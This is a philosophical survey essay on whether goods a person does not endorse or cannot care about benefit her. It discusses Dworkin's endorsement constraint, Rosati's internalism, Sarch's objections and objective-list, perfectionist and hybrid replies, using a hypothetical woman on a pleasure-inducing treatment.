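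The two requirements also differ over whose attitude counts. Railton asks what a person would be drawn to if she were rational and aware, while Dworkin asks what she actually believes, now or later. James Griffin's position falls between them, according to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*. He thought that a person's good depends on what she would want if she were informed, but that she must also want it herself by the time she gets it. On his view, making me study quantum physics doesn't benefit me if I have no interest in it, even if my informed self would like me to study it. Likewise, Mara-Plus's wishes can show what would be worth offering to Mara, but life B does her no good while she remains indifferent to it.

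### Hurka's case for mild coercion

Thomas Hurka, a perfectionist, replied to Kymlicka in 1995 by separating two versions of the constraint. In the strong version, an activity has no value for a person who doesn't endorse it, while in the weak version it has less. Hurka thinks the strong version is absurd. Sládeček illustrates why with Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, whose dissatisfaction with their work didn't make it worthless, since others consider it extraordinary. These examples directly show only that the work was good, so a defender of the constraint can still ask whether it was good for Kafka.

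Hurka's other point, that only the strong version supports state neutrality, is harder to avoid. Suppose knowledge and achievement keep half their value for someone who doesn't endorse them. Life A is then worth 10 and life B 11, so B is better for Mara even though the pleasure is the only thing in it she endorses. If endorsement increases a good's value but isn't required for it, a large enough good can outweigh the lack of endorsement.

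Hurka also describes ways force might produce the right attitude. A professional philosopher knows that reading philosophy is the best thing he could do this evening, but he can't resist the television. His wife forces or tricks him into reading. He may later be grateful, because she strengthened a motive he already had. In other cases, a person forced to do something worthwhile gets used to it and comes to do it for its own sake, as may happen to pupils made to read Shakespeare at school.

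Sládeček answers that a man may accept this from his wife and still object if the police come round to switch off the television, because people give those close to them a licence that they don't give the state. That is a good reason for the state not to interfere, but it doesn't show that the philosopher would be any worse off for having read the book. Kymlicka claimed that imposed goods bring no benefit, and Sládeček's reply doesn't refute Hurka's counterexample to that claim. Thexample is weak for a different reason. The philosopher already believes in philosophy, so his wife overrides a craving without opposing his convictions, whereas Mara has no such conviction for anyone to strengthen.

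Hurka then asks about a government that bans only the worst of ten activities, leaving people to choose among the other nine for their own reasons. He assumes that the banned activity is evil, so that doing it makes a life worse than doing nothing would. Even if someone then drifts into a pastime she doesn't endorse, she has moved from below zero up to zero, which is also an improvement under the constitutive view. The argument is valid if endorsing an evil activity can't make it good for the person. Dworkin has to accept that it can't, since he denies that conviction is enough.

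A suitable activity is hard to find. Hurka uses the example of people who would outlaw homosexuality because they consider it evil, and Sládeček objects that a state can't base its laws on one group's religious or emotional reaction. Activities that clearly are evil, such as making others suffer, are already illegal for reasons unrelated to the offender's good. Weinstock (1999) holds in *Neutralizing Perfection* that reason bears on people's beliefs about the good life but doesn't settle them. If he is right, a government won't have an agreed ranking from one to ten to work with.

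Hurka also argues that banning a worthless activity takes away nothing of value, because endorsement can't add value where there is none. Sládeček points out that people enjoy worthless activities, and asks whether pleasure should then be removed from the list of goods. Mara's life illustrates this objection. Even if her treatment lacks other goods, most list theorists count pleasure as one, so taking it away would deprive her of something good.

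### Arneson and the poet who thinks nothing of her poem

The American philosopher Richard Arneson, who had once identified welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, rejected every version of the constraint in 1999. His main example is Samantha, who has written an excellent poem. She denies that it has any value or improves her life, because she has accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" without thinking about it. Arneson admits that she would be better off still if she appreciated the poem, but he finds it unreasonable that a bad theory should cancel all of the achievement's value for her. The constraint gives a person a veto even if her reasons for withholding endorsement are weak or confused, or she has none.

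A defender of the endorsement constraint can say that the poem is good as a poem without being good for Samantha. Arneson asks us to compare two lives that are alike except that one includes the excellent poetry, and he expects most people to judge that one better for the person living it. Some will, but the comparison makes it easy to confuse a more admirable life with one that is better for the person, a mistake Heathwood warned against with his trombone player example.

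Arneson also offers an explanation of the constraint's appeal. Endorsing something usually helps a person to get it and to benefit from it, and he thinks people mistake this psychological fact for a truth about what a benefit is.

Arneson uses his second example against a weaker constraint, which requires only some positive attitude. Samantha now loves someone who loves her in return, but she has adopted the Stoic view that attachments make a life worse, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She is equally detached from her other accomplishments and gets plenty of contentment elsewhere. The weaker constraint implies that the relationship has no value for her, which Arneson finds very hard to believe.

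Arneson is right about that, but his examples count much more against Dworkin's view than against Railton's. Samantha's aesthetic theory is silly, so a rational and aware Samantha would give it up and might well be drawn to her poem. In the second example she loves the other person, and love is obviously a way of being engaged by someone, whatever she believes about it philosophically. A philosopher who thinks that a good must be able to attract a person can therefore agree with Arneson about both cases. They show that a theory can cut a person off from her own good, but not that something could be good for her if nothing in her would ever respond to it.

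*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* tries to save part of the constraint by arguing that a listed good benefits a person unless she would reject it after reflection, free from ignorance and psychological distortion. Samantha's rejection doesn't count because she hasn't thought her theory through. But if someone knows the good well and still judges, after sincere reflection, that it has no place in her life, then it doesn't benefit her.

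This helps Samantha, but it offers Mara less than she might expect. The paper distinguishes rejecting a good from being neutral about it, and lets the good count for a neutral person. Mara is neutral, so on this view knowledge would benefit her unless she reflected and rejected it. Her indifference made her case troubling, but it wouldn't stop knowledge from benefiting her. If she did reject knowledge, she would probably say that only pleasure matters. The paper names thoroughgoing hedonism as a borderline case, where it isn't clear whether the rejection is rational.

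Dworkin's own wording has the same gap. He says that a component can't make a person's life better for her if she thinks it has no value. This covers the misanthrope, who has an opinion about love, but not obviously someone who has never formed one.

### Wilkinson's objections

In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003), T. M. Wilkinson argues that the constraint is not credible for some kinds of important mistakes people can make about their lives, and that for other kinds it is too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wants.

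Suppose a man wrongly thinks friendship is worthless. If the endorsement constraint applies to him, he gets nothing from his friends, which is hard to believe when they have stood by him for forty years. Another man values both friendship and money but greatly overrates money and works every evening. If someone forces him to go home early and see his friends, he gets more of a good he already endorses. He was wrong about how much friendship mattered, and the constraint doesn't forbid correcting that. Yet this kind of mistake is very common, and a critical paternalist would be happy to be allowed to correct it.

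Dworkin could extend the constraint to cover a person's ranking of goods as well as the goods themselves. But then any misjudgement of their relative importance would cancel a benefit, and the constraint would have incredible results in even more cases.

Arneson made a related point in the same year. A person left to herself may drift from one goal to another without really affirming any of them, while coercion might push her towards a way of life that she comes to think best. Anyone who cares about endorsement then seems to have a reason to favour the coercion. Sládeček replies that she may think well of the drifting too. A woman who now values her career and family can look back on her easy-going years as right for that time, and needn't wish that somebody had cut them short.

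Wilkinson's second objection is that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds. Suppose a girl's parents force her to play the piano at ten. At thirty she is glad of it, and at sixty she decides it was a waste. If only her attitude at the time counts, the lessons did her no good at ten, and Dworkin can no longer use his own example. If later approval counts retroactively, whether the lessons benefited her at ten depends on what she thinks at thirty. If her last opinion decides the matter, a bitter week at the end of her life can cancel the value of decades of music she loved. Comparing the number of years she approved with the number she didn't avoids that result, but it is hard to see why the value of her playing should depend on which number is larger.

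Finally, Wilkinson denies that the value of integrity supports Dworkin's opposition to paternalism. Dworkin defines integrity as a fit between a person's life and her convictions, and changing either can produce that fit. Forcing someone into a life she rejects destroys the fit for a while, but it may return if she comes to believe in her new life. A person can also lack integrity when nobody is interfering with her. Hurka's philosopher lives less by his convictions when he watches television than when he reads the book his wife has forced on him, although Dworkin could answer that a man who reads because he has to isn't yet living *out of* his convictions. Even if integrity is very valuable, it doesn't follow that everything else is worthless without it. Dworkin needs the further claim that integrity comes before all other goods, which someone who prefers the additive view will deny.

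### Mara approves later

Suppose a relative takes Mara off most of her treatment and makes her study. While she sees no point in studying, she is worse off on the constitutive view, with 6 points instead of the 9 she had before. Three years later she says that learning has made her life better and that she is glad he did it. If her approval counts and applies retroactively to the whole period, life B is now worth 16 points, and the paternalism wasn't self-defeating.

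The relative couldn't know this in advance. Let *p* be the probability that Mara will come to give genuine approval. The expected value of forcing life B on her is then 16*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 10*p*, which is greater than 9 if *p* is more than 0.3. These figures are also invented, but they show how Dworkin's conclusion changes once he has let the piano lessons count. Whether critical paternalism is worth the risk then depends on how likely people are to come to give genuine approval.

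Dworkin can give two reasons why forcing a good on someone is less likely to benefit her. First, he can require that Mara's approval be genuine, which depends largely on how she came to approve. She may have learned what it is like to understand something difficult, which would improve her judgement of the two lives. Or she may have been afraid of her relative, or unable to face the thought that she had lost three happy years for nothing. An observer might not be able to tell these cases apart. Second, he can point out that even if her approval is genuine, Mara has lost something because somebody else identified what was valuable in her life. But he has to accept that other goods can outweigh this loss, since otherwise the piano lessons wouldn't have benefited the child.

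### The treatment produces the approval

Now suppose that nobody interferes, and that Mara endorses her engineered pleasure only because the treatment makes her. If the treatment acts on her convictions directly, as hypnosis would, Dworkin can't count her endorsement as genuine. On the constitutive view, her pleasure then adds nothing to her life. Neither do her little knowledge and few achievements, which she doesn't endorse, so life A is worth zero. Forcing her into life B wouldn't help, because she wouldn't endorse that either.

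It is hard to believe that someone so happy gets no benefit from her happiness. Dworkin might reply that the pleasure serves her volitional interests, since she wants it and has it, but not her critical interests. That is more plausible, but then we can no longer use the constraint to determine which life is better for her overall. The reply also gives her no defence against a paternalist, who can say he is overriding the treatment's effects and not a conviction of hers.

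Whether Mara's approval fails the test depends on what the treatment does to her judgement. Everyone's convictions have causes they didn't choose, including temperament and upbringing, so an artificial cause alone can't disqualify a conviction. If Mara can still follow an argument for giving up the treatment, and might be persuaded by a good one, her approval has about as much authority as a naturally cheerful person's. If no argument could move her while the treatment lasted, her approval has very little.

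Because the treatment is reversible, Mara could stop it for a few months and reconsider. Her answer then might conflict with the one she gives on the treatment, which would raise Wilkinson's difficulty about changes of mind again. The untreated answer isn't automatically better, since low spirits also distort judgement. By the same standard, if the relative gave her a drug that made her believe in the value of learning, her gratitude to him would be no more genuine than her present contentment with the treatment.

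## The capacity to care: Rosati's version and Sarch's attack, 1996 to 2011

Dworkin made a person's good depend on what she actually believes, now or later. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), the American philosopher Connie Rosati required less, holding that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Her reason was that a person's good can't be alien to her and must be "made for" or "suited to" her. Velleman had made a similar point by contrasting a person's good with morality. In a passage quoted in Sarch's *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009), he wrote that moral rules apply to people whatever their temperaments, but "a person's own good is indeed tailored to him".

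A person can be capable of caring about something without yet caring about it. A girl who has never heard a string quartet doesn't care about quartets, but she may be capable of loving them, in which case Rosati's requirement allows that they could be good for her. What the requirement allows depends largely on what "capable" means, because one person might come to care after a good lesson and another only after brain surgery.

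### Two-tier internalism

Rosati began with *simple internalism*, which requires only that the person could care about the thing under some conditions. Sarch explains why this is too weak with the example of a man who could care about making money only if he had a lobotomy. Simple internalism allows that money may be good for him because he wants it in some possible situation, even though that situation seems to have nothing to do with him.

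*Strict internalism* requires that the person could care about a proposed good without any marked change in her present condition. This is too strong, because her present condition may be what stops her from caring. A concussed man may be unable to care about anything except his headache, but we don't conclude that nothing could be good for him.

Rosati therefore asked, as Railton had, what the person would want for herself under better conditions. Not every change of conditions will do. A man may not care at all what he would want if a religious cult had indoctrinated him. Rosati's solution was to let the person's own concerns determine which conditions count. The result is *two-tier internalism*, on which X can be good for a person A only if there are conditions C that satisfy two requirements:

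1. If A were in C, and thought about her actual situation as someone about to enter it, she would care about X for her actual self.
2. In ordinary optimal conditions, A would care about what she would want for herself in C.

Ordinary optimal conditions require only that A is awake, not drugged or hypnotised, thinking calmly and rationally, and not overlooking readily available information.

The first tier closely resembles Railton's account, in which the adviser also considers what to want as someone about to take the actual person's place. But Railton sets the same conditions for everyone's adviser. Rosati had objected in 1995 that a person might not care what such an adviser wanted for her, and the second tier turns this objection into a rule. If Mara, thinking clearly, would not care what Mara-Plus wanted for her, then Mara-Plus's wishes can't establish that anything is good for Mara.

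So Rosati lets a person veto her adviser, while Dworkin lets her veto the good itself. Arneson's poet Samantha gets no benefit from her poem under Dworkin's constraint. She may still benefit under Rosati's, since a person with foolish opinions about poetry can care what she would think if she knew more about it.

Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, describes the second tier as an indirect link between a person's motives and her good. She may feel no pull towards the choice that would be best for her, but if she cares what a wiser version of herself would want, she would feel some pull once she saw that the wiser version wanted it.

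### Five arguments for the requirement

Rosati gave five arguments for a requirement of this kind. Alexander Sarch answered them in his dissertation and then in an article, *Internalism about a person's good* (Sarch 2010), which appeared in print in 2011. He thinks all five fail, even as arguments for simple internalism.

**Judgement and motivation.** If a man says exercise would be good for him but has no inclination to do any, we may doubt that he means it. Many philosophers think sincere judgements about one's own good normally come with some motivation, and Rosati asked what could explain this. One explanation is that such judgements express approval instead of stating facts, but then there would be no facts about a person's good for a theory to describe. Rosati proposed instead that only things a person can care about can be good for her.

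Sarch replies that people are often wrong about their own good. Suppose a man wrongly judges that fame would be good for him and is drawn to it. Rosati's requirement applies only to things that really are good for him, so it can't explain why he is drawn to fame. This reply succeeds because, if people are motivated by true and false judgements alike, the explanation must lie in their making the judgement rather than in what is actually good for them.

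Rosati argued that nothing would have value in a world without creatures who could respond to value. She inferred that being good for someone must consist in some connection with that person's motives. The only alternative she saw was Moore's view that goodness is a property outside the natural world, which makes it mysterious how anyone could detect it.

Sarch points out that philosophers such as Philippa Foot offer another alternative, explaining a creature's good by the characteristic capacities and functions of its species. Those are natural facts, but they need not motivate the creature. Many perfectionists hold such a view, so Rosati's argument overlooks the opponents she most needs to answer. The fact that value requires creatures doesn't help her argument either. Sarch observes that there would be no salami without creatures who make sausages, but it doesn't follow that being salami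 consists in motivating anyone.

Suppose a woman could not care about something under any conditions, and concludes that it isn't good for her. Rosati asked what evidence anyone could give that she is wrong.

According to Sarch, this confuses convincing the woman with having evidence that she is wrong. Perhaps nobody could convince her, but she could still be mistaken. If Rosati means that no evidence could count against the woman's conclusion, then Rosati is assuming what she set out to prove. Sarch is right about the logic, but Rosati's question is still a fair challenge. A perfectionist would answer it by pointing to the woman's human capacities, and would then have to show that facts about those capacities are evidence about what is good for *her*.

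Rosati took her fourth argument, which is about obligation, from Velleman. We ought to care about our own good, and nobody can be obliged to do what she cannot do, so a person must be able to care about anything that is good for her.

Sarch's reply depends on what "ought" means. If it means that a person has some obligation, which other considerations may outweigh, he denies that she must be able to fulfil it. His example is Jack, who promises his girlfriend that he will care more about Wagner's operas and then finds that he can't. If "ought" means what a person should do all things considered, the fact that something is good for her doesn't imply that she ought to care about it. If it means what she should do for her own sake, caring may be a bad idea, because people who strive for happiness often fail to find it.

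The example of Jack is not very convincing, since he arguably owed his girlfriend only an honest attempt. The point about happiness is better. A defender could answer that a person need only welcome a good once she has it, but would then have to explain why she is obliged to welcome it.

Rosati's last argument, from autonomy, is that a creature's good must suit its nature, and that a central part of a person's nature is her ability to govern her own life by reason. Something can play a part in her self-government only if she can care about it. Sarch thinks that if any of the five arguments works, this one does.

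Sarch's counterexample is Mark, who loves torturing small animals and whom neither therapy nor drugs can cure. Sarch thinks it would be good in itself for Mark not to enjoy this, even though giving it up would go completely against his nature. But this example is about Mark's peculiar tastes, while Rosati was talking about the capacity for self-government that he shares with other people. We can also easily confuse what would be good for Mark with what would be good for the animals, or would keep him out of trouble with his neighbours.

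The argument from autonomy therefore survives Sarch's counterexample, but it gives Rosati less than she needs. A perfectionist also believes that a person's good must suit her nature as a rational being, and he will conclude that Mara should develop her reason even if she could never care about doing so. To rule this out, Rosati has to add that nothing can be good for a person unless it can play a part in how she governs herself. A perfectionist has little reason to accept that, and pleasure seems to benefit people who did nothing to choose it.

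The same difficulty affects the positive view Rosati defends in *Welfare and Rational Fit*, that being good for someone is a relation of fit that gives reasons. A perfectionist can say that knowledge fits any rational being. Rosati's requirement thus still rests largely on Railton's intuition that an unreachable good would be intolerably alien. Hawkins shares the intuition but calls the disagreement about it "a seemingly unbridgeable divide".

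### The ascetic who doesn't want his desires satisfied

Sarch also argues that two-tier internalism is false. Rosati had said that her requirement "most directly tests theories rather than alleged goods", so he applies it to several theories of well-being and finds that none passes.

Sarch starts with a deliberately crude theory on which only money is good in itself. Siddhartha has no interest in money, and would have none under any conditions whose results he would care about. Two-tier internalism implies that money can't be good for him, so the theory fails. Hedonism fails in the same way. Stoicus, a character Sarch borrows from the philosopher Fred Feldman, has decided after much thought that he never wants to feel sensory pleasure again, and he would decide the same if he were more intelligent and better informed.

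Sarch argues that two-tier internalism conflicts even with desire theories, which make a person's good depend on what she wants. Sarch's example is Stoicus Jr., an ascetic who has decided that he doesn't want any of his desires satisfied. He is calm and rational, and nothing short of hypnosis or brain surgery would change his mind. Desire theories imply that satisfying his desires is good for him, which two-tier internalism rules out.

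Sarch then designs a theory to fit Rosati's requirement, on which what is good for a person is the satisfaction of the desires she would have, on her actual self's behalf, in conditions she accepts as relevant. He tests it on Jerry, who in those conditions wants only love, knowledge, health and happiness. The satisfaction of such desires isn't one of those four things, so this theory fails too. Sarch concludes that if two-tier internalism were true, no theory of well-being would be. Since some theory must be true, he rejects two-tier internalism.

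The example of Jerry suggests a problem with the test. One would expect the theory to count love, knowledge, health and happiness as good for Jerry, and he would care about all four. Sarch gets a conflict only by insisting that the good thing is the combination of Jerry's wanting love and getting it. He insists on this because he accepts that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic features. If a woman wants an apple and gets one, her wanting it isn't an intrinsic feature of the apple, so Sarch infers that the value must belong to the larger state that includes her desire.

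Hawkins distinguishes two meanings of "intrinsic value", which helps a desire theorist resist this. It can mean the value a thing has because of its intrinsic features, or the value it has as an end rather than as a means. Railton's requirement concerns what is good for a person as an end, and he holds that value is relational. An apple could be good for the woman as an end partly because she wants it. Stoicus Jr. would then be no problem for a desire theory. He sometimes wants to meditate, and meditation could be good for him even though he is disgusted by the satisfaction of his desires when it is described in those words. Sarch considers this version of the desire theory but rejects it because it violates his principle about intrinsic features.

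Sarch's argument still counts against hedonism, because pleasure is what hedonists say is good and Stoicus doesn't want it. Many people who find Railton's requirement attractive would accept that result. But that result doesn't refute two-tier internalism, because to do that Sarch would have to show that every theory fails.

In a footnote, Sarch raises a problem that is harder to dismiss, though he thinks more work could probably fix it. Suppose a man believes that fasting for ten days gives him special insight, and would still believe it in ordinary optimal conditions. Under two-tier internalism, what he would want while delirious with hunger is then relevant to his good. Hawkins raises the opposite problem. Even if there were conditions in which people could reliably recognise their own good, some people wouldn't accept those conditions as authoritative, which would break the link between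 their motives and their good.

So some people will choose badly if their own concerns determine which conditions count, but some won't care about the results if a philosopher fixes the conditions for everyone. Rosati could demand more of ordinary optimal conditions, for example by requiring that the man know what hunger does to judgement. But each added requirement makes the person who accepts or rejects the adviser less like the actual person and more like Railton's adviser.

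### What Mara could come to care about

Sarch acknowledges that his argument does not work against simple internalism, which later writers revived in a new form. The weakness of simple internalism is that it excludes so little. Consider three versions of Mara, all equally content and equally indifferent to knowledge. *Teachable Mara* could come to love learning through ordinary teaching. *Alterable Mara* would remain indifferent however well she was taught, but would love learning if surgeons changed her brain. *Unreachable Mara* could never love it, whatever anyone did. The table shows whether each requirement allows knowledge to be good in itself for each Mara.

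| | Teachable Mara | Alterable Mara | Unreachable Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple internalism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strict internalism | Yes, unless teaching would change her markedly | No, if the surgery would change her markedly | No |
| Two-tier internalism | Yes, if she would care what her taught self wanted for her | Only if she would care what her altered self wanted for her | No |

"Yes" means only that the requirement doesn't rule knowledge out. A list theorist would still have to show that knowledge is good for Teachable Mara, but her present indifference is no longer an objection to his view. Unreachable Mara is the only one for whom all three requirements certainly rule out the claim that she is missing something good in itself for her.

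But if we take the requirement literally, there may be no Unreachable Mara. A skilled enough surgeon might be able to make any human brain love learning, while destroying most of what made the patient who she was. If that operation counted as proof that Mara can care about learning, the requirement would protect nobody. So we have to count only changes that would leave her recognisably herself, and whether Alterable Mara differs from Unreachable Mara depends on which changes those are.

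Teaching changes the brain too, so the answer can't be simply that teaching preserves a person and changing her brain doesn't. If a drug lifts a man's depression and he starts to enjoy the piano again, nobody thinks the drug has replaced him. A better test is how much of the person's character, memory and attachments would survive. If surgery gave Mara curiosity but left her sense of humour and her love for her friends as they were, she might well care what the curious Mara would want for her. If it replaced nearly everything she cared about, the new woman's love of learning would show only what was good for the new woman, even if she had Mara's body and many of her memories.

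Hawkins describes a case nearer to the borderline, that of Martha, an artist with recurrent depression. Medication would relieve it and make healthy relationships possible, but it would slightly alter her personality and make her art worse. Hawkins thinks the medicated life could be the best one for Martha even if knowing all about it didn't motivate her to choose it. Two-tier internalism implies that this life can't be good for her if only the medicated Martha would want it for her and Martha, in a calm moment, wouldn't care what the medicated Martha wanted. Hawkins's verdict would be much harder to accept if the medication changed Martha more, leaving her with different loyalties and no interest in anyone she used to know.

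Mara's case is more complicated because her treatment may already have changed her. Ordinary optimal conditions exclude being drugged. If the treatment counts as a drug, then under two-tier internalism the test is what Mara would care about without it, not her contented indifference while she is on it. Suppose she loved learning until the treatment began. Stopping it would change her brain, but it would also bring back a person she used to be. If she had always been incurious, an operation to make her love learning would create someone new. Even her former self isn't always the right one to consult. After thirty years on the treatment, with friends and habits acquired in that time, Mara may have less in common with the young woman who loved learning than with a slightly more curious version of her present self.

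We would also struggle to find out which Mara we were dealing with. If ten tutors have failed to interest her, she may need a better tutor or an operation, or she may be unreachable. A relative who is sure that knowledge is good for her can always say that nobody has yet found the right way to teach her.

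## How defenders of objective goods answered, from 1999

A relative who thinks knowledge is good for Mara can defend that view without finding out whether anyone could teach her to love it. He can say that knowledge would be good for her even if she never cared about it, that the goods worth having already include some caring, or that these goods suit her as a human being whatever her tastes. He can also admit that she would get less from a good she doesn't care about, and argue about how much less. Defenders who give these replies concede different amounts to the alienation objection, and Richard Arneson concedes the least.

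### Goods that leave a person cold

Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, concluded that something can make a person's life better without her having any particular attitude to it. His example is Samantha, who thinks nothing of her own excellent poem and doesn't want the love she has. In a passage quoted in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, Arneson wrote that the goods in a life "need not be tinged with enjoyment nor colored by desire".

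Arneson had once held that a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences she would have after full and calm deliberation. He changed his mind partly because people in terrible circumstances often lower their desires to match what they can get. Better information will correct someone who wants little because she is confused about her situation. But Arneson also considered a person whose ability to want more is permanently damaged. She would still endorse her small desires when fully informed and thinking clearly, so his old theory implied that satisfying them gave her a good life.

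This example also threatens Railton's requirement, because even a rational and aware version of the damaged person might not be attracted to a larger life. Railton could answer that the injury still harmed her. Without it, she would have wanted more and might have got it, so the injury may have made her life worse even if the larger life would no longer be good for her. We may also be reacting partly to the injustice in the example. Mara has suffered no injustice, and it is less obvious that she is badly off.

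Critics of Arneson's view often worry that it would let a miserable person count as very well off. He replied that a good list would include satisfaction, and would require a certain amount of it, from any source, before a life counted as satisfactory overall. On the invented scale used for Mara's two lives, life A (the treatment) has 9 points of pleasure and 1 each of knowledge and achievement, while life B (less treatment, more study) has 6, 5 and 5. If the minimum is 5 points of pleasure, life B passes, even though none of its pleasure comes from learning or accomplishing anything. With a minimum of 7, it would fail despite its higher total.

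So Arneson can avoid endorsing a life of miserable scholarship for Mara. But his view still implies that ten of her sixteen points in life B would come from things that mean nothing to her, and he doesn't try to avoid this.

Arneson explains what he means by a good life by mentioning the wish people express when a friend has a baby. They hope that the child's life will be good for the child, and not merely useful or morally correct. This wish doesn't clearly support his view of what makes a life good. People wish a newborn knowledge and achievement before it cares about either, but they presumably also expect the child to grow up to enjoy them, since few would wish a child a long, distinguished research career that never interested it.

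### Attitudes inside the goods

Fletcher tries to keep the list and satisfy the objector as well. He distinguishes two ways in which a good might depend on a person's attitudes:

- **AD1:** X cannot be good for someone unless she has a favouring attitude towards X.
- **AD2:** Whether someone *has* the good X depends on her favouring attitudes.

Friendship shows the difference. Two people who feel no affection for each other aren't friends, so friendship depends on attitudes in the second sense. But a list theorist can hold that friendship is good for friends whether or not they also favour being friends, a view that violates AD1.

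Fletcher thinks that everything on his list (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue) necessarily includes favouring attitudes. Even achievement does, because a person achieves something only if she was aiming at it, and an aim is at least rather like a desire. He thinks this is enough to respect Railton's intuition. On his view, the lists that do alienate people contain things like filling a certain social role or doing a certain kind of work, which someone could have in full while loathing them.

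Fletcher also argues that hedonists can't use AD1 against him, because they violate it too when they count his ascetic's unwanted pleasure as good for the ascetic. A hedonist might reply that a pleasure consists of a sensation and a desire for that sensation, so the ascetic must want it. Fletcher answers that the ascetic wants not to be in that combined state, and hedonists still count the state as good for him. Some hedonists would add that pleasure engages him simply by being felt. But if they can appeal to an attitude that is part of the good itself, Fletcher can too. His argument doesn't work against subjectivists, since they can deny that the ascetic's pleasure benefits him.

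However, an attitude that is part of a good may be directed at something other than that good. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, points out that a man who wants his friend to be happy need not want friendship. He may have made the friend without ever wishing for friendship. This is not very worrying in the case of friendship, because someone who loves his friends is hardly alienated from his own good, even if he has no opinion about friendship in general.

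Achievement is a more serious problem. Fletcher's account requires only that a person aim at something and succeed, and the aim can be as slight as wanting to get the work out of the way. In life B, Mara aims to finish each task and does, so her achievements count even though she is indifferent to having accomplished anything. She has the engagement that Fletcher builds into achievement, but she is still alienated.

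Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list because he thinks adding it to achievement and virtue would count the same benefit twice. He also couldn't include it by arguing that it contains a favouring attitude, because knowing something involves believing it, and believing isn't favouring. The student in the compulsory geology course believes what she learned about mountains but doesn't care about it.

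A list theorist could instead add a narrower good, such as finding out something one wanted to know, which includes the right attitude by definition. But Mara never wanted to know, so she would not gain this good. The theorist would also have to explain why knowledge is good for people only when they want it. The obvious explanation is that wanting it makes it good, which is what subjectivists say.

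Without knowledge, Mara's two lives are much closer in value. With the remaining goods weighted equally, life A is worth 10 and life B is worth 11. If a point of achievement is worth less than three quarters of a point of pleasure, life A is better. Someone could therefore accept Fletcher's whole list and agree with Mara.

### Suited to human nature

Rosati said that a person's good must suit her. Perfectionists can agree, and say that it must suit her as a human being. Light suits a fern even though a fern has no tastes. Perfectionists will say that knowledge likewise suits a creature that can reason, and that Mara's indifference to it doesn't show that it is bad for her, just as a child's dislike of vegetables doesn't show that they fail to nourish him.

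Haybron, in *Well-Being and Virtue*, tests this with the case of Angela, a 62-year-old British diplomat who has served with great distinction and can afford to retire with her husband to a villa in Tuscany. Nobody would begrudge her the retirement, but she takes another post instead. Haybron stipulates that she would have died at the same time and in the same way if she had retired, so the two lives differ only in how she spends her last years.

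Retirement seems better for Angela, even though the job would let her exercise more of her talents. A perfectionist might say that retirement has its own excellences, such as time for the people she loves. Haybron grants this, but he sees no credible sense in which retiring would make her or her activities more excellent overall. If well-being consists in exercising human capacities, then Angela would gain by giving up retirement in Tuscany for the job, which most people would call a sacrifice.

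Angela may care about her work, so hers isn't a case of alienation in Railton's sense. It counts against perfectionism because more excellence doesn't always mean more well-being, even for someone who cares about what she is doing. A list theorist can accept this by saying that the pleasures of Tuscany outweigh the lost achievement, but someone who counts only the exercise of capacities can't. *Well-Being and Virtue* also calls perfectionist treatments of pleasure deeply implausible. Mara's case gives this charge some support, since a perfectionist who thinks her pleasure makes no difference to how well she is doing prefers life B by 10 to 2.

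Thomas Hurka avoids the counterexample by treating perfection as a value distinct from well-being. He can then say that Angela's years in the job make her life more excellent, even though retirement would have been better for her. This position is coherent and may well be right about Angela, but it gives up the claim that the alienation objection was attacking. If Mara's relative wants her to study because an educated life is more excellent, he isn't urging it for her sake and can't say that she would benefit, so he isn't being a paternalist. He needs a different argument to show that she should put up with his efforts to improve her life.

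Hurka might reply that "for her sake" adds nothing. Bruno-Niño, in *Fit and Well-Being*, cites Hurka's 2021 argument that phrases like "good for" and "well-being" express no evaluative concept separate from plain goodness. But Hurka can't easily combine this with the reply that perfection is a second kind of value alongside well-being, because he would be denying that well-being is a separate kind of value.

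Perfectionists who keep to well-being still claim one advantage over list theorists, which is that they can explain why the items on the list are there. But von Kriegstein argues in *Perfection and Success* that perfectionism produces a plausible list only because its defenders use such a list at every stage to shape the theory's details. For example, human beings are very good at deceiving each other, and a perfectionist who leaves deceit out of the central human capacities probably does so because he already thinks that it doesn't make a life better. If von Kriegstein is right, the appeal to human nature gives Mara no independent reason to believe that knowledge is good for her.

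### The worry about deprivation

Someone who accepts everything Mara says about her own good may still feel that she is missing something. Yelle (2014), in *Alienation, Deprivation, and the Well-being of Persons*, thinks a theory of well-being has to account for this too. Theories that tie a person's good closely to her attitudes avoid alienating her from it, but they have trouble explaining how a contented person could be deprived. Theories based on human nature explain deprivation easily, but the more they include in human nature, the more people they will alienate.

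Yelle's compromise is to ask what is good for someone as a *person*, meaning a being with certain powers of thought and will, including those needed for autonomy. This standard assumes less about people than one based on human nature. His example comes from the writer Jorge Luis Borges, who described his own blindness and that of other authors. A theory based on the species would count any loss of sight as a deprivation, but Borges thought blindness was not a total misfortune for some of these writers, because it sharpened their memory or gave them a new focus. They still had the capacities they needed to live as persons.

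On this view, Mara's ignorance matters less than how the treatment affected her judgement. If she can still reflect on how she lives and change it, she has the capacities Yelle cares about, and her lack of interest in geology is not a great loss. If the treatment has left her unable to question how she lives, she has lost something important, however content she is.

Yelle admits that the old difficulty can return. If autonomy requires people to shape their lives by constant critical reflection, his theory would alienate many who have never wanted to live that way. A less demanding conception would alienate few people, but it would also imply that few are deprived. Yelle balances the two worries sensibly, but a perfectionist will say that his theory leaves out most of what Mara lacks.

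### Enjoying the good

Hybrid theorists accept part of each side's view. Woodard explains in *Hybrid Theories* that they mostly hold that well-being depends partly on the objective value of what is in a person's life and partly on how she evaluates it. Derek Parfit suggested such a view in 1984. He wrote that perhaps neither pleasure nor knowledge has much value alone, and what is good for someone is to engage in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* (2025) says that a person does well by getting something objectively good and endorsing it, so a swim in the lake benefits her only if swimming is worthwhile and she is in favour of it.

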